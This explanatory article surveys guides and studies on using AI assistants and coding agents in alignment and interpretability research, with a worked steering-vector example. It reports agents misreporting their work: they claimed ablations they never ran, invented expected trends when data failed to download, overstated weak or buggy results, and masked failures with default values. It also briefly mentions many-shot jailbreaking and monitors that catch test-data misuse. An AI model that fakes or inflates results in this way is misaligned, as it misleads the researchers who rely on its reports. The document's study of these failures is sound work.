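# Guides to AI-assisted workflows in alignment and interpretability research

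## What are these guides, and what did safety researchers do before them?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Part of it is theoretical, close to mathematics or philosophy. The empirical part consists of experiments on existing language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to find out when they misbehave and what prevents it. Mechanistic interpretability, a neighbouring field, studies how a neural network works by examining its weights (the numbers that training fixes) and its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Experiments in both fields take a lot of small, quick programming, and researchers now hand much of it to language models. Several of the more experienced researchers have published guides to working this way.

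The guides cover two kinds of tool. A language-model assistant is a chat window or code editor that answers questions and writes text or code while a person directs each step. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and acts on the output over many steps with little supervision. Its user can leave it to run an experiment, but the result may only look finished. Both tools work within a context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Training gives a model a lot of information about popular programming libraries but none about last week's failed experiment, so someone has to paste in the notes. Much of the advice is therefore about choosing what goes into the window, which is called context engineering.

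### What the work consists of

An empirical alignment researcher starts with a question about behaviour, such as whether a model has some awareness of its own situation. She writes prompts that might bring the behaviour out and a script that sends hundreds of them to the model. She reads the answers, picks a measure, plots the results and decides what to run next. She writes the paper last. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) allows two to four weeks or more for this, partly because drafting tends to reveal missing experiments.

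Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025) recommends a beginner exercise that shows the routine on a small scale. The student has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs both sets through a small model such as GPT-2, and records the activations at a middle layer. Subtracting the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones gives a list of numbers called a "steering vector". The student adds this vector to the activations while the small model generates new text, and asks another language model to rate how happy the text sounds. If the ratings go up, the vector has captured something to do with happiness. Even if the student writes all the code, the exercise uses language models to write the data and rate the results, as well as studying one.

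Experiments like this finish in minutes and need little computing power. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers should often make a new plot every few minutes while exploring. His earlier post *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up. In his experience, exploration often takes more than half of the time, and researchers spend much of it working out what is happening at all.

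Papers mostly report the result and leave out the abandoned prompts and the decision to drop an approach after two fruitless hours. Newcomers have to learn about these from a mentor. Mentors who have given the same advice many times eventually write it down. Perez presents his post as a collection of tips he had already given to other people, and his criteria are what he looks for in collaborators. John Hughes, his co-author on a later guide, was his mentee in 2023 through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones.

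These posts mostly appear on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much of the field publishes, and readers share and adapt them. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, refers readers of its *SWE AI safety project guide* to Perez's tips. Nanda passed Hughes and Perez's advice on to his mentees, warning them that interpretability experiments are often much shorter than Hughes and Perez's. One reader of Nanda's posts condensed them into standing instructions for his coding agent, though he said he had not systematically tested how much this helped.

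### Before the guides

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, a small group that wanted to build AI tools for alignment research asked alignment researchers how they worked, and twenty-two people answered. The group had GPT-3 in mind and suspected that most of the field underrated its abilities.

Respondents spent most of their time reading, writing, brainstorming and discussing ideas. Coding took up the most time for only some of them. One put coding and debugging at 70 to 75 per cent of the hours spent on interpretability, and another, who trained systems by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), put programming at half. Respondents spent few hours on feedback and conversation but rated those hours among the most valuable. About half published mainly on the Alignment Forum. One complained that coding up new ideas is slow, and that a person working alone has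 to relearn each part of the code every time they return to it. Others had trouble turning an intuition into mathematics, or could not tell whether an idea was good enough to share.

The organisers also described tools that did not yet exist and asked people to assume that they worked. Many respondents strongly agreed that an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher, giving feedback on drafts, would help them. They were less interested in a mirror of the Alignment Forum with posts and comments by GPT. One respondent wanted a tool for expanding outlines to show whether an argument holds up, and fix it if not, instead of filling the gaps as convincingly as possible. People still have this worry about newer models. The survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole, since it had only 22 volunteers and the organisers used GPT-3 to condense the open answers. It is better evidence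 of what people wanted before they had capable tools, which was above all good criticism of their work.

The group also wanted the tools ready before stronger models arrived, so that alignment work would benefit first. It kept most of the project private because it feared the same tools would speed up work on making AI more capable.

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, discussed that fear in 2024. He had mostly used versions of Claude older than Claude 3. He found them useful for programming because, even if the code was junk at first, he could keep pointing out the problems until it ran. In an unfamiliar language, this could be faster than writing the code himself. He found them useless for his own research because they agreed with whatever he said, summarised his points back to him, and usually got structured reasoning wrong when they attempted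 it. The difference puzzled him because both tasks turn an informal description into a formal object, a program in one case and a set of axioms in the other.

Demski worried that if models speed up ordinary machine-learning engineering but not safety thinking, each better model will put capabilities further ahead. He concluded that making models comparatively more useful for safety work should be a safety priority in its own right. He proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers, who would build tools and train models on the researchers' detailed corrections. He also wanted models to behave more like collaborators, because the ones he knew reminded him of a nervous intern who runs off to write a report before hearing the whole request.

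Demski said he had no systematic experiments. He suggested that models help beginners more than experts, and that he might simply be a worse programmer than safety researcher. One reader objected that many people who work on safety spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics, where the models may well help. Another had never succeeded with long conversations but found models useful for nebulous technical questions when asking one at a time and rephrasing. Demski usually typed pages of half-formed thought into a single conversation, so his method may have been partly at fault. His verdict also concerns models from 2023 and early 2024, and it would be a mistake to apply it to current ones.

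The objection about ordinary work partly explains who wrote the guides. The gap Demski described favored researchers whose work consists largely of short scripts over philosophers of alignment, and nearly all of the guides come from the first group.

A post from the same year by Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, shows how that camp worked before AI assistants became central. Perez gave rough weights to what makes a strong collaborator. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70 per cent, driving the project's direction for 20, and clear communication and everything else for the remaining 10. Implementation speed alone accounts for 45 of those 70 points. In his view, a collaborator who is doing really well can discuss an idea with him one day and report the next day whether it worked.

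To reach that pace, he recommends trying the cheapest version of an idea first:

1. Type 10 to 100 messages into an ordinary chat window and adjust the prompt according to the mistakes that come back.
2. Add between one and ten worked examples to the prompt, then as many as will fit.
3. Sample several answers to each question and keep the best one by an automatic score, a method called best-of-N.
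4. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples.
5. Use reinforcement learning only as a last resort, because it takes more computing power and more complicated code.

Ideas that fail then usually do so on the first or second rung, after an afternoon's work. He also advises keeping runs under about 16 hours, so that an experiment launched in the evening is ready to read in the morning, and cutting the test set to 1,000 or even 300 examples to stay under that limit. The figure of 300 comes from experiments he and colleagues ran for a research prize, and is one of the few numbers in this literature backed by data.

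Perez explicitly leaves interpretability out of his scope. He treats language models mainly as the thing under study, and coding as a human skill that improves with practice, keyboard shortcuts and time spent working beside a faster colleague. He says his own implementation speed was bad six months into doing research. He gave implementation speed more weight than any other criterion, and it is the one that coding assistants have since changed most.

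### The guides since 2025

The change was quick. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that he had made little daily use of language models until a few months earlier, when he set out to become a "power user". By then he thought that anyone entering a new field without them was making a mistake. The main guides, roughly in order, are these:

- In 2025 Hughes and Perez, in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, wrote for new researchers, such as those starting MATS. Much of the post concerns terminals, editors and shared code, but the two already call code-assisting tools essential to their projects.
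- Nanda's guide, last updated on 2 September 2025, is for people trying to enter mechanistic interpretability, many of them without a mentor. It covers language models both for learning the field and for writing code. He expected the part on learning to go out of date fast, and in July 2026 it still carried the same date.
- Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) comes from a company that does interpretability research, and addresses teams that want agents to run experiments as well as build software.
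- On 16 December 2025 Bau (2025), in *Vibe Coding*, described handing a programming project over to an agent and no longer reading the code in detail. David Bau runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, and his essay is for anyone who programs.
- BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* (2026) is a short piece for newcomers with about 30 hours to spend on a first project. Vibe coding means having a model write code that the user does not read in full.
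- *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* (2026) is for working researchers who already hand whole experiments to agents. It draws mostly on Claude Opus 4.8, with a caution that later models may call for different practices.

Some related posts are for people who want to improve the tools. *Automating AI safety* lists projects, each taking one week to three months, that would make coding agents better at safety experiments. Most of its examples come from interpretability. *Human guided agentic research* (2026) sets out a longer research agenda. A commenter objected that it focused too much on the failures of current models and that such tools and frameworks often become outdated quickly. The guides also become outdated, so their remarks on particular products are mostly of historical interest.

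Nearly all of this advice rests on personal experience. The 2026 tips came "mostly through trial and error". Bau's rules come from one project, a web page that draws fractals, and he had not tried them on an interpretability experiment. BlueDot Impact gives reasons for its advice but no data. Goodfire reports several months of daily use across a company, with examples of what its agent found. It has also released a set of interpretability tasks to try agents on, but says that it has not rigorously audited them and that they are not formal benchmarks. Nanda noticed that his MATS scholars were much better than those of six months before, and credits a good part of the difference to better models. That may be right, but the scholars were also different people, and he had six more months of mentoring experience. None of these writers timed the same work with and without the tools.

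Agreement among the guides is weaker evidence than it seems. Perez wrote one, which BlueDot Impact points its students to, and co-wrote another, which Nanda recommends to his mentees. People who tried agents and gave up are also less likely to publish a guide.

Researchers have begun to check agents' output more systematically. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, presents MechEvalAgent, a framework that tests whether automated interpretability research followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same result when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. Among other failures, it found agents claiming to have run ablation studies (experiments that remove part of a model to see what changes) when the code showed they had not. The speaker says that MechEvalAgent also relies on agents, and that nobody yet has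 good tools for evaluating those.

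## How do the guides say to write experiment code with an assistant?

The guides from early 2025 assume that a researcher writes her experiments in an editor with a built-in language model. Hughes and Perez recommend Cursor, a modified version of Microsoft's VS Code. The user can highlight a block of code and ask for a rewrite, ask the model questions in a chat panel, or let it complete lines as she types. They thought Cursor, at $20 a month, was the best value on their list of tools. The list also includes Devin, an early coding agent that cost $500 a month and once got stuck on style checks because it had the wrong version of Python.

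Products and prices have changed since then, but the guides' ways of filling the context window still apply.

### Habits and code in the context window

A rules file is a text file of standing instructions about how the team works, which the editor passes to the model along with the user's requests. (Cursor looked for one named .cursorrules.) Hughes and Perez mention rules files in a single line. *Cursor Rules in Research Computing*, a post from the Cooperative Computing Lab at the University of Notre Dame, covers them in more detail. Its writer had used Cursor for over a year and found rules the most consistently useful feature. The lab's rules are short and cover coding style, the software the project uses, the layout of its folders and how the group runs things, with details as specific as a maximum line length or "always use pytest" (a tool for automatic tests). Without them, the user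 has to repeat these preferences in each new conversation. The lab also keeps its rules under version control, the system that records changes to the code.

Hughes and Perez list two tools for giving a model the code itself. The first, repo2txt, takes the address of a GitHub project and returns text to paste into a chat. They suggest using it to get to know an unfamiliar codebase by asking a model about it. The second, code2prompt, is a command-line tool that turns a whole project into a single prompt.

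Nanda uses the same tool to help the model write better code. In his experience, models are far more helpful with the relevant library's source code in the context window. He also shares a folder of ready-made context files for interpretability questions, with a default file for people who do not know which one they need. Providing source code is well suited to interpretability libraries because they have far fewer users than the big machine-learning libraries, and they change. When Nanda wrote, TransformerLens, which he recommends for complex experiments on smaller models, was testing its third version, so a model working from memory could easily have written code for an older one. A large library takes up a lot of the window. He recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had room for a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

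### Which code can go unread

Hughes and Perez distinguish two modes of research. In de-risk mode, the researcher wants to find out quickly, with as little engineering as possible, whether an idea deserves more time. She works in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its output and lets her run one piece, or cell, at a time, and she skips documentation and strict coding standards. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, started as a notebook of about 50 lines. Perez tends to be in this mode for 75 per cent of his work, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team mostly works this way for initial experiments.

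Extended project mode is for longer collaborations and for experiments that need a lot of computing power or complex infrastructure. The team moves its code from notebooks into scripts and modules, writes tests, and reviews one another's changes. Small programs called pre-commit hooks block new code that contains syntax errors or unused variables. Hughes and Perez think this effort is worthwhile because one bug can force a team to rerun days or weeks of experiments, and they have seen code review catch many bugs.

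Hughes and Perez are writing about review by colleagues and do not discuss whether a researcher may leave a model's code unread, but their reason for lighter review in de-risk mode applies there too. The notebook only has to support a decision about whether to continue. If a bug makes a bad idea look good, the team has a fair chance of finding out when it rebuilds the experiment. Hughes and Perez say rebuilding often catches bugs, partly because people run notebook cells out of order and get results that the code as written would not give. In extended mode, somebody has to read the code, because the paper reports its numbers and other people build on it.

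This reasoning works less well for negative results. If a bug in unread de-risk code makes a good idea look bad, the researcher drops the idea and never rebuilds anything. One commenter on the post gives advice that helps. He would not give up on a fine-tuning experiment before trying at least 1,000 training examples, and when something fails he simplifies it further to find which part is at fault. He debugs mainly by plotting and printing results, and wants to see whole training curves as well as final scores. A researcher can do all of this without reading the code, and in de-risk mode it is probably a better use of ten minutes.

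A person who rebuilds a notebook as a script has to work through each line and may notice one that makes no sense. An assistant can do the conversion in a minute and copy the mistake into the script. A team that relies on rebuilding to find bugs should have someone read the script, or at least compare its numbers with the notebook's.

Some other habits that Hughes and Perez recommend for different reasons also suit work with assistants. They give each experiment its own dated folder, with the scripts numbered in the order they ran. They save every input, output and setting in a file that is easy to search. They accept duplicated code in these folders. A researcher can then ask the assistant to copy last week's working script and change one thing, and the researcher can then read only the lines that changed.

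### When an experiment takes a minute

Nanda agreed with most of this but pointed out that interpretability projects often stay in de-risk mode for almost their entire length, with minutes or even seconds between experiments. *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, an older guide, similarly says that newcomers who have learned the basics should be able to run simple experiments on small models within minutes.

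At that speed the assistant can become the slow part. If it takes five minutes to write and test a script, the delay hardly matters before one of Perez's overnight runs, but a researcher running a 30-second experiment spends most of her time waiting and may forget why she wanted the plot. She needs a quick, small change to a notebook that is already open, such as the same plot for a different layer. The notebook also keeps the model under study in memory, whereas an agent that runs scripts has to load it again each time. Loading takes seconds for GPT-2, but for a large model it can take longer than the experiment.

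Hughes and Perez's teams review their code only after a project leaves de-risk mode, so a project that never leaves it misses that review. As a remedy, Nanda recommends re-implementing the key experiments by hand before writing up if a model wrote most of the code.

### Nanda's coding advice and what has changed since

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda calls it a mistake not to use language models as a core part of coding. He too recommended Cursor, and told readers to attach the documentation of the libraries they use so that the model has it in context. (He makes an exception for people learning a new library, who should try writing the code themselves first.)

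He dictates many of his instructions. In a comment on Hughes and Perez's post, he described talking vaguely at his laptop about which experiments should happen, with a speech-to-text program feeding Cursor, and watching them happen. He doesn't edit the transcript because models understand it anyway. Dictation probably also helps because people include more when they talk, and the model often lacks details that seem too obvious to type. For instructions he will reuse, he describes the task, his criteria and the failures he wants to avoid, and has a model write the prompt. If the prompt works badly, he tells the model what went wrong and asks for a new version.

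He was more cautious about agents. He called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tempting but bad for learning and for iterating on an experiment, and kept it for first drafts and throwaway work. He preferred Cursor because it made the model's code easier to read. If an agent's draft had a lot of bugs, he advised reading the code or starting over. Demski's method in 2024 had been to keep pointing out problems until the program ran. But a researcher also needs to know that the program's numbers are right, and after ten rounds of patches she may have a script that runs but that nobody understands.

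Nanda has not published a newer version of this advice, and a note he added to the guide in December 2025 is about research directions. Other people have described what changed as agents improved.

Agents have become easier to supervise from inside an editor. Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei, who wrote a tutorial on coding agents for machine-learning research, runs Claude Code as a VS Code extension. He prefers it to the command-line version because it shows the code before and after each suggested edit side by side, and the two scroll together. This removes much of Nanda's reason for preferring Cursor, though it only helps researchers who look at the edits before accepting them.

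Wei also advises researchers to focus on the structure of their code rather than on single lines. He finds that Claude can navigate a messy codebase but a person cannot, so the researcher should decide how the code fits together, mainly for her own benefit. He thinks research code mostly needs two devices from software engineering. A dataclass collects related values, such as all the settings of an experiment, under one name. An abstract class lists the functions that every variant of something must provide. For example, if a project compares four ways of steering a model, each must provide the same "build the vector" and "apply the vector" functions, so the researcher knows where to look in all four. Wei's example of this way of working is Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who said in 2020 that he no longer did any coding. Torvalds mostly merges other people's changes and explains by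 email what he wants.

Assistants have also changed early feasibility checks. In February 2026, the programming blogger Simon Willison quoted the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to test a new idea by putting together something clumsy himself or asking a student to run something short. Now Papailiopoulos gets a first answer "basically for free, in terms of human effort", and the check involves only him, Claude Code and a few days of computing time (Willison, 2026). This is de-risk mode with almost all the programming handed to the assistant. He does not say how often the first answer turns out to be right, and he says he does not know what the change means for research in the long run.

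### Bau's two kinds of vibe coding

Bau describes two ways to vibe code. A programmer can delegate small tasks and stay informed about what the program does, or she can let the agent build a system too complex for her to follow. He compares coding with AI to driving and coding by hand to walking. Wei uses the same comparison to argue that nobody should try to outrun a car.

Hughes and Perez's modes only partly match this. If a 50-line notebook that nobody has read gives an odd result, someone can still understand the code in five minutes, so it belongs with the delegated small tasks. A codebase that has grown for three months in extended mode can become too complex to follow even if people reviewed every change. Wei's advice about structure is meant to prevent that.

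Whether it is safe to build software without understanding its code depends a lot on whether its mistakes are easy to see. In a project like Bau's, a badly drawn fractal usually looks wrong. Researchers can also check a page for browsing transcripts by comparing a few of them with the files. But if a script computes how often a model lies, the researcher can't tell from the percentage alone whether it is right. For code that produces measurements, it is better to delegate small pieces and stay informed about how they work, and most of the advice from Nanda and from Hughes and Perez assumes this approach.

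### Turning research advice into rules

Most rules files are about code, but some researchers have tried to include research judgement in them. The best-documented case is the reader who turned Nanda's posts into standing instructions for Cursor's agent. He works at an organisation that is building an automated safety researcher. His rules include a section of research principles taken mainly from *How I Think About My Research Process*.

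He tested the rules by having the agent repeat one of the emergent misalignment experiments with part of the training data removed. In these experiments, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. He gave the agent a link to the code and a short instruction, and kept revising the rules until it could finish without help and in few steps. The agent had failed with his older, simpler rules. With the new ones, it succeeded using either Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet and worked much more efficiently.

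He tried the rules on a single task, and he both wrote and judged them. The timing also matters, because he did this work in February 2025, when 3.7 Sonnet had just come out, and Nanda published the post in April. He added that Cursor had since changed its own built-in instructions, so he could not tell how much his still helped. He also said that his instructions did not equip the agent for a completely new research project. The improvement probably came from the practical instructions, and the research principles remain untested.

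Some research advice is easier to turn into rules for an agent than other advice. Nanda tells people to stop before any experiment longer than 30 minutes and think of faster ways to learn the same thing. A rule could have the agent estimate the running time first and, if it is above 30 minutes, propose two faster versions. Hughes and Perez ask themselves what result they expect before starting, and a rule could have the agent ask for a prediction and write it at the top of the notebook. Nanda also advises people to follow their curiosity while noticing when it leads them astray, which is much harder to turn into a rule because an agent cannot check whether it has complied.

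Researchers also add rules in response to annoyances. Another researcher's published instructions for Claude Code warn, in capitals, that the shortcuts for the computing cluster do not work in background tasks unless the agent loads them first. The file also tells the agent to give the file and line number whenever it mentions a piece of code. If the researcher asks it to assume something about the code, it should not check, because he may be writing that part himself. The file includes an optional mantra for the agent to repeat before coding, which begins "I must not hide failures or bloat my code." The mantra addresses a common problem with coding agents, which often add code that substitutes a default value when part of a program fails, so the script finishes and the failure never shows.

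### A worked example: the happiness vector

Nanda's steering-vector exercise is short enough to follow from start to finish. He outlines it and warns readers to leave out the first token of each prompt and to try many strengths for the vector. The other choices below are one sensible way to fill in the details.

A researcher opens a notebook, puts the TransformerLens documentation in the context window and dictates a request for a happiness vector in GPT-2 Small, built in five steps, with the assistant stopping after each step to show its output. The stops matter most because if the assistant writes all five steps at once, she will see a final chart and have little idea which step to suspect if it looks strange.

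She first asks for 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, in pairs that describe the same kind of event at about the same length, such as a phone call with good news and one with bad news. The assistant writes the request to another language model and the code that saves the replies. She then reads all 64 prompts, which takes a few minutes. She may find duplicates, leftover list numbers, or a set of happy prompts that all end in exclamation marks. Any consistent difference between the two sets, including punctuation, will end up in the vector, and the code will still run without errors.

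The researcher next asks the assistant for code to collect the activations. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and between layers it represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. She specifies the middle layer and every token except the first, whose activations are often unusually large. She also asks the code to average within each prompt before averaging across prompts, so that long prompts do not count for more than short ones. The code should process the prompts one at a time, which takes seconds for a model of this size. Running them together means padding the shorter prompts with filler tokens, which distort the averages if the code fails to exclude them. To check the result, she prints the tokens of one prompt and looks at which one the code dropped. Some libraries automatically insert a marker at the start of a text, and the code should drop that marker. If there is no marker, the code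 drops the first real word.

The third step is one line of arithmetic:

*v* = (average of the happy prompts) − (average of the sad prompts)

The assistant can get the order wrong, which gives a sadness vector. A good check is to write ten new sentences, five happy and five sad, and measure how far each lies along *v*. Measuring the original 64 prompts proves little. The happy ones will almost certainly come out higher, because with 768 numbers and only 64 prompts, a vector built this way tends to separate the prompts that went into it even when the labels are random.

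The fourth step is the steering. While GPT-2 writes, the code adds a multiple of *v* to the activations at the middle layer. A multiple of 1 moves the average sad prompt exactly onto the average happy one, so it makes a natural unit. The researcher asks for a range, perhaps from −4 to 8 and including 0, on 20 neutral openings such as "This morning I went to". The assistant writes a hook, a function that the library calls in the middle of the model's computation and that can change the activations there. She has three quick tests for it:

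- At a multiple of 0, the text should match the ordinary output exactly, provided that the model always picks its most likely next token.
- At a very large multiple, the text should turn to nonsense. If it does not change at all, the hook is not running.
- After the experiment, an ordinary run should give ordinary text again. In a notebook, a hook left over from an earlier cell can go on steering the model without any sign of it.

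Finally, another language model rates how happy each text sounds from 1 to 10. The researcher specifies that this model sees the texts in random order and without the multiples. The assistant writes the rating prompt and the code that extracts the number from each reply. She should check how that code handles a reply with no number, since counting it as 0 would lower the average. She also scores about 20 of the texts herself before looking at the model's ratings. A separate rating for whether the text makes sense is worth adding, because a strongly steered GPT-2 may repeat cheerful words and still get a high happiness rating.

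She plots both ratings against the multiple. In a successful run, the happiness rating rises over a range in which the text still makes sense. Finally, she asks the assistant for the same plot for a random vector of the same length as *v*, which it can produce in a minute by changing one line. If the random vector raises the happiness ratings as much as *v* does, *v* has not captured happiness, and she should go back to the 64 prompts.

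## How much of an experiment can be handed to an agent?

In the happiness-vector example, the researcher has the assistant stop after each step so she can look at its output. A coding agent could run all five steps alone and return the final plot. Since 2025, several groups have given agents much larger pieces of research, up to a whole conference paper, and the results have depended heavily on the kind of task.

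### Why experiments are harder to delegate than software

Goodfire distinguishes developer agents from experimenter agents. A developer agent builds or fixes software, which should be efficient and easy to maintain. An experimenter agent runs experiments that people can learn from, and it should return valid conclusions. Companies have mostly built developer agents because public code repositories supply far more training data on good software than on good experiments, more customers want software, and the best-known benchmarks test software development.

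An experimenter agent's work is also harder to check than a developer agent's. A developer agent can run a project's tests and keep editing until they pass, but an experimenter agent has no such test for when to accept a null result or when a result is too good to be true. Researchers learn to judge this from experience, and Goodfire found that its agents lacked that judgement and erred towards optimism. When a download failed, an agent might draw the trend it expected the data to show. Agents also described an F1 score of 0.5 (mediocre on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1) as "meaningful signal", and accepted 100 per cent accuracy that a bug had produced. To limit this, Goodfire has a second agent criticise the first one's work, sometimes while the experiment is still running.

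Agents also miss context that a team hasn't documented. A developer can often add a feature knowing only the current code, but an experiment may depend on a Slack discussion of last month's results, or on somebody knowing to avoid an idea they already tried. Goodfire thinks even the best file of standing instructions cannot make up for this.

Goodfire's experimenter agent, Scribe, still did some useful work. In one test, the researchers gave it Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, along with the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler features. They asked it only to find interesting features related to known biology. It found one that responds to ribosomal RNA, a feature that Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported in the Evo 2 preprint. Scribe also steered an image generator with the difference between smiling and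 frowning faces, the same subtraction that produced the happiness vector, and looked for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi. A person can check some of this quickly, because biologists know where the ribosomal RNA genes are and anyone can see whether a face is smiling. But Goodfire picked the examples and gives no success rate.

Assigning several agents to the same task makes more sense for experiments than for software. Five agents writing the same feature waste effort or break one another's code, but five agents studying the same open question will probably try different approaches, and one useful finding justifies running them all. Goodfire also counts it as replication when they all reach the same conclusion. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people, because agents that run on the same model may share a mistaken assumption.

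### A live notebook on a rented machine

Goodfire's main lesson is to let the agent run code in a live notebook, so the agent doesn't have to reload the model after every trivial error. Notebooks also keep the project tidier. Agents that work with scripts tend to write new files instead of editing old ones, leaving near-duplicates with names like run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py. A notebook keeps the code, plots and notes for one experiment together, and Goodfire has its agent give each notebook a date and a descriptive title. The company released its notebook connection for use with Claude Code and similar agents.

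Seer is a small open-source library that builds a similar workspace for interpretability. Its developers say on Manifund, a site for funding research projects, that they want to shorten the time between having a hypothesis and testing it, and to let researchers use their own techniques without rebuilding infrastructure each time. The researcher lists the code, files, software and models that an experiment needs. Seer then starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on the cloud service Modal, so she doesn't have to set up the remote machine by hand. The agent works there through a notebook that she can watch as it fills up. Because the whole set-up is written as code, she can rerun it with a different prompt or tool and compare the results.

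In one case study in Seer's documentation, an agent uses interpretability tools to investigate a model that researchers had trained to secretly assume its user is female. In another, an agent repeats an Anthropic experiment on introspection using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Typical runs take 10 to 60 minutes on a machine that costs one or two dollars an hour. A catalogue entry for the library, *ajobi-uhc/seer*, lists its last change as 8 February 2026, so a new user should check that it still works with current agents.

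At these prices a researcher can start more experiments than she can review. Goodfire calls the backlog "validation debt" and thinks it is worse in software, where a team can end up with a program that nobody understands, as Bau warned. Goodfire argues that unreviewed experiments don't stop anyone from working on related questions, but this is true only as long as nobody builds on them. If an agent uses an unreviewed result to choose its next experiments, one early error can invalidate everything that follows.

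### Agents with a score to improve

Early in 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set up eight agents as a small research team, four running on Claude and four on OpenAI's Codex, each with its own GPU. According to *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, a blog post that quotes his account, the agents had to remove one component, the logit softcap, from his small language-model project nanochat without making the model worse. He tried both letting them work independently and having a "chief scientist" agent hand out work to junior ones. He found the agents "very good at implementing any given well-scoped and described idea" but bad at coming up with ideas. They skipped strong baselines and did not control for computing time. One claimed to have discovered that a network with a larger hidden size (more numbers per layer) reached a lower error, and Karpathy had to explain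 that bigger networks trained for longer generally do.

His next system, autoresearch, had a narrower job. An agent repeatedly changes a small model's 630-line training code, and an automatic score shows whether each change helped. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements that together made training 11 per cent faster. A score that takes training time into account also rules out the hidden-size mistake, because a bigger network takes longer to train. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to work this way, though he admits their code is far more complex.

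The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has similar results. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credited to both an agent and a person. Teams had built all four agents specifically for machine-learning research. METR's analyst judged the four changes to be real improvements, but none of them deep. He did not take this as strong evidence that agents have fewer deep ideas than people, since there were only four records and nobody had disclosed how much computing the agents used.

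The largest test on alignment itself came from Anthropic's fellows programme in August 2026. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The list includes deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. For each behaviour, a group of agents first surveys the literature. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

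1. The agent proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
2. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or answers copied from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes on a leaderboard that all five agents can read.

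For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training)

If a model answers honestly 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to 100 per cent. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the share closed across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent cannot score well by specialising in the others.

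The best method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that the agents had tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points with confidence. All ten winning methods therefore passed even though they lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

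For comparison, 28 people spent up to eight hours devising a method. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the behaviours. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them. The agents saw a score after every attempt, and reporting the best of about 150 noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards.

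A chart in Anthropic's shorter summary makes the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. On deception, it shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. But the human figure is the average of six people's proposals, and the summary says the agents' best method performed 20 per cent better than the best of those proposals.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. A poor starting idea does little harm when the agents have time for about 150 attempts and a score to sort good ones from bad, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Karpathy's view that ideas were the weak point. The agents' own ideas were not especially varied. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one published technique, training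 the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### Agents with an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score. An agent was given the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, and the researchers who wrote each paper reviewed the agent's work. Since the papers were not yet public, the agent could not look up the answers. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables has shifted away from the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, GPU time and open access to the internet.

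The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. The team had asked colleagues beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve, and nine of the eleven who answered expected they would. Only one bug, in the software that ran the agents, needed a human fix. People also gave the agents an extra day, for a total of six, and asked for a clearer rewrite.

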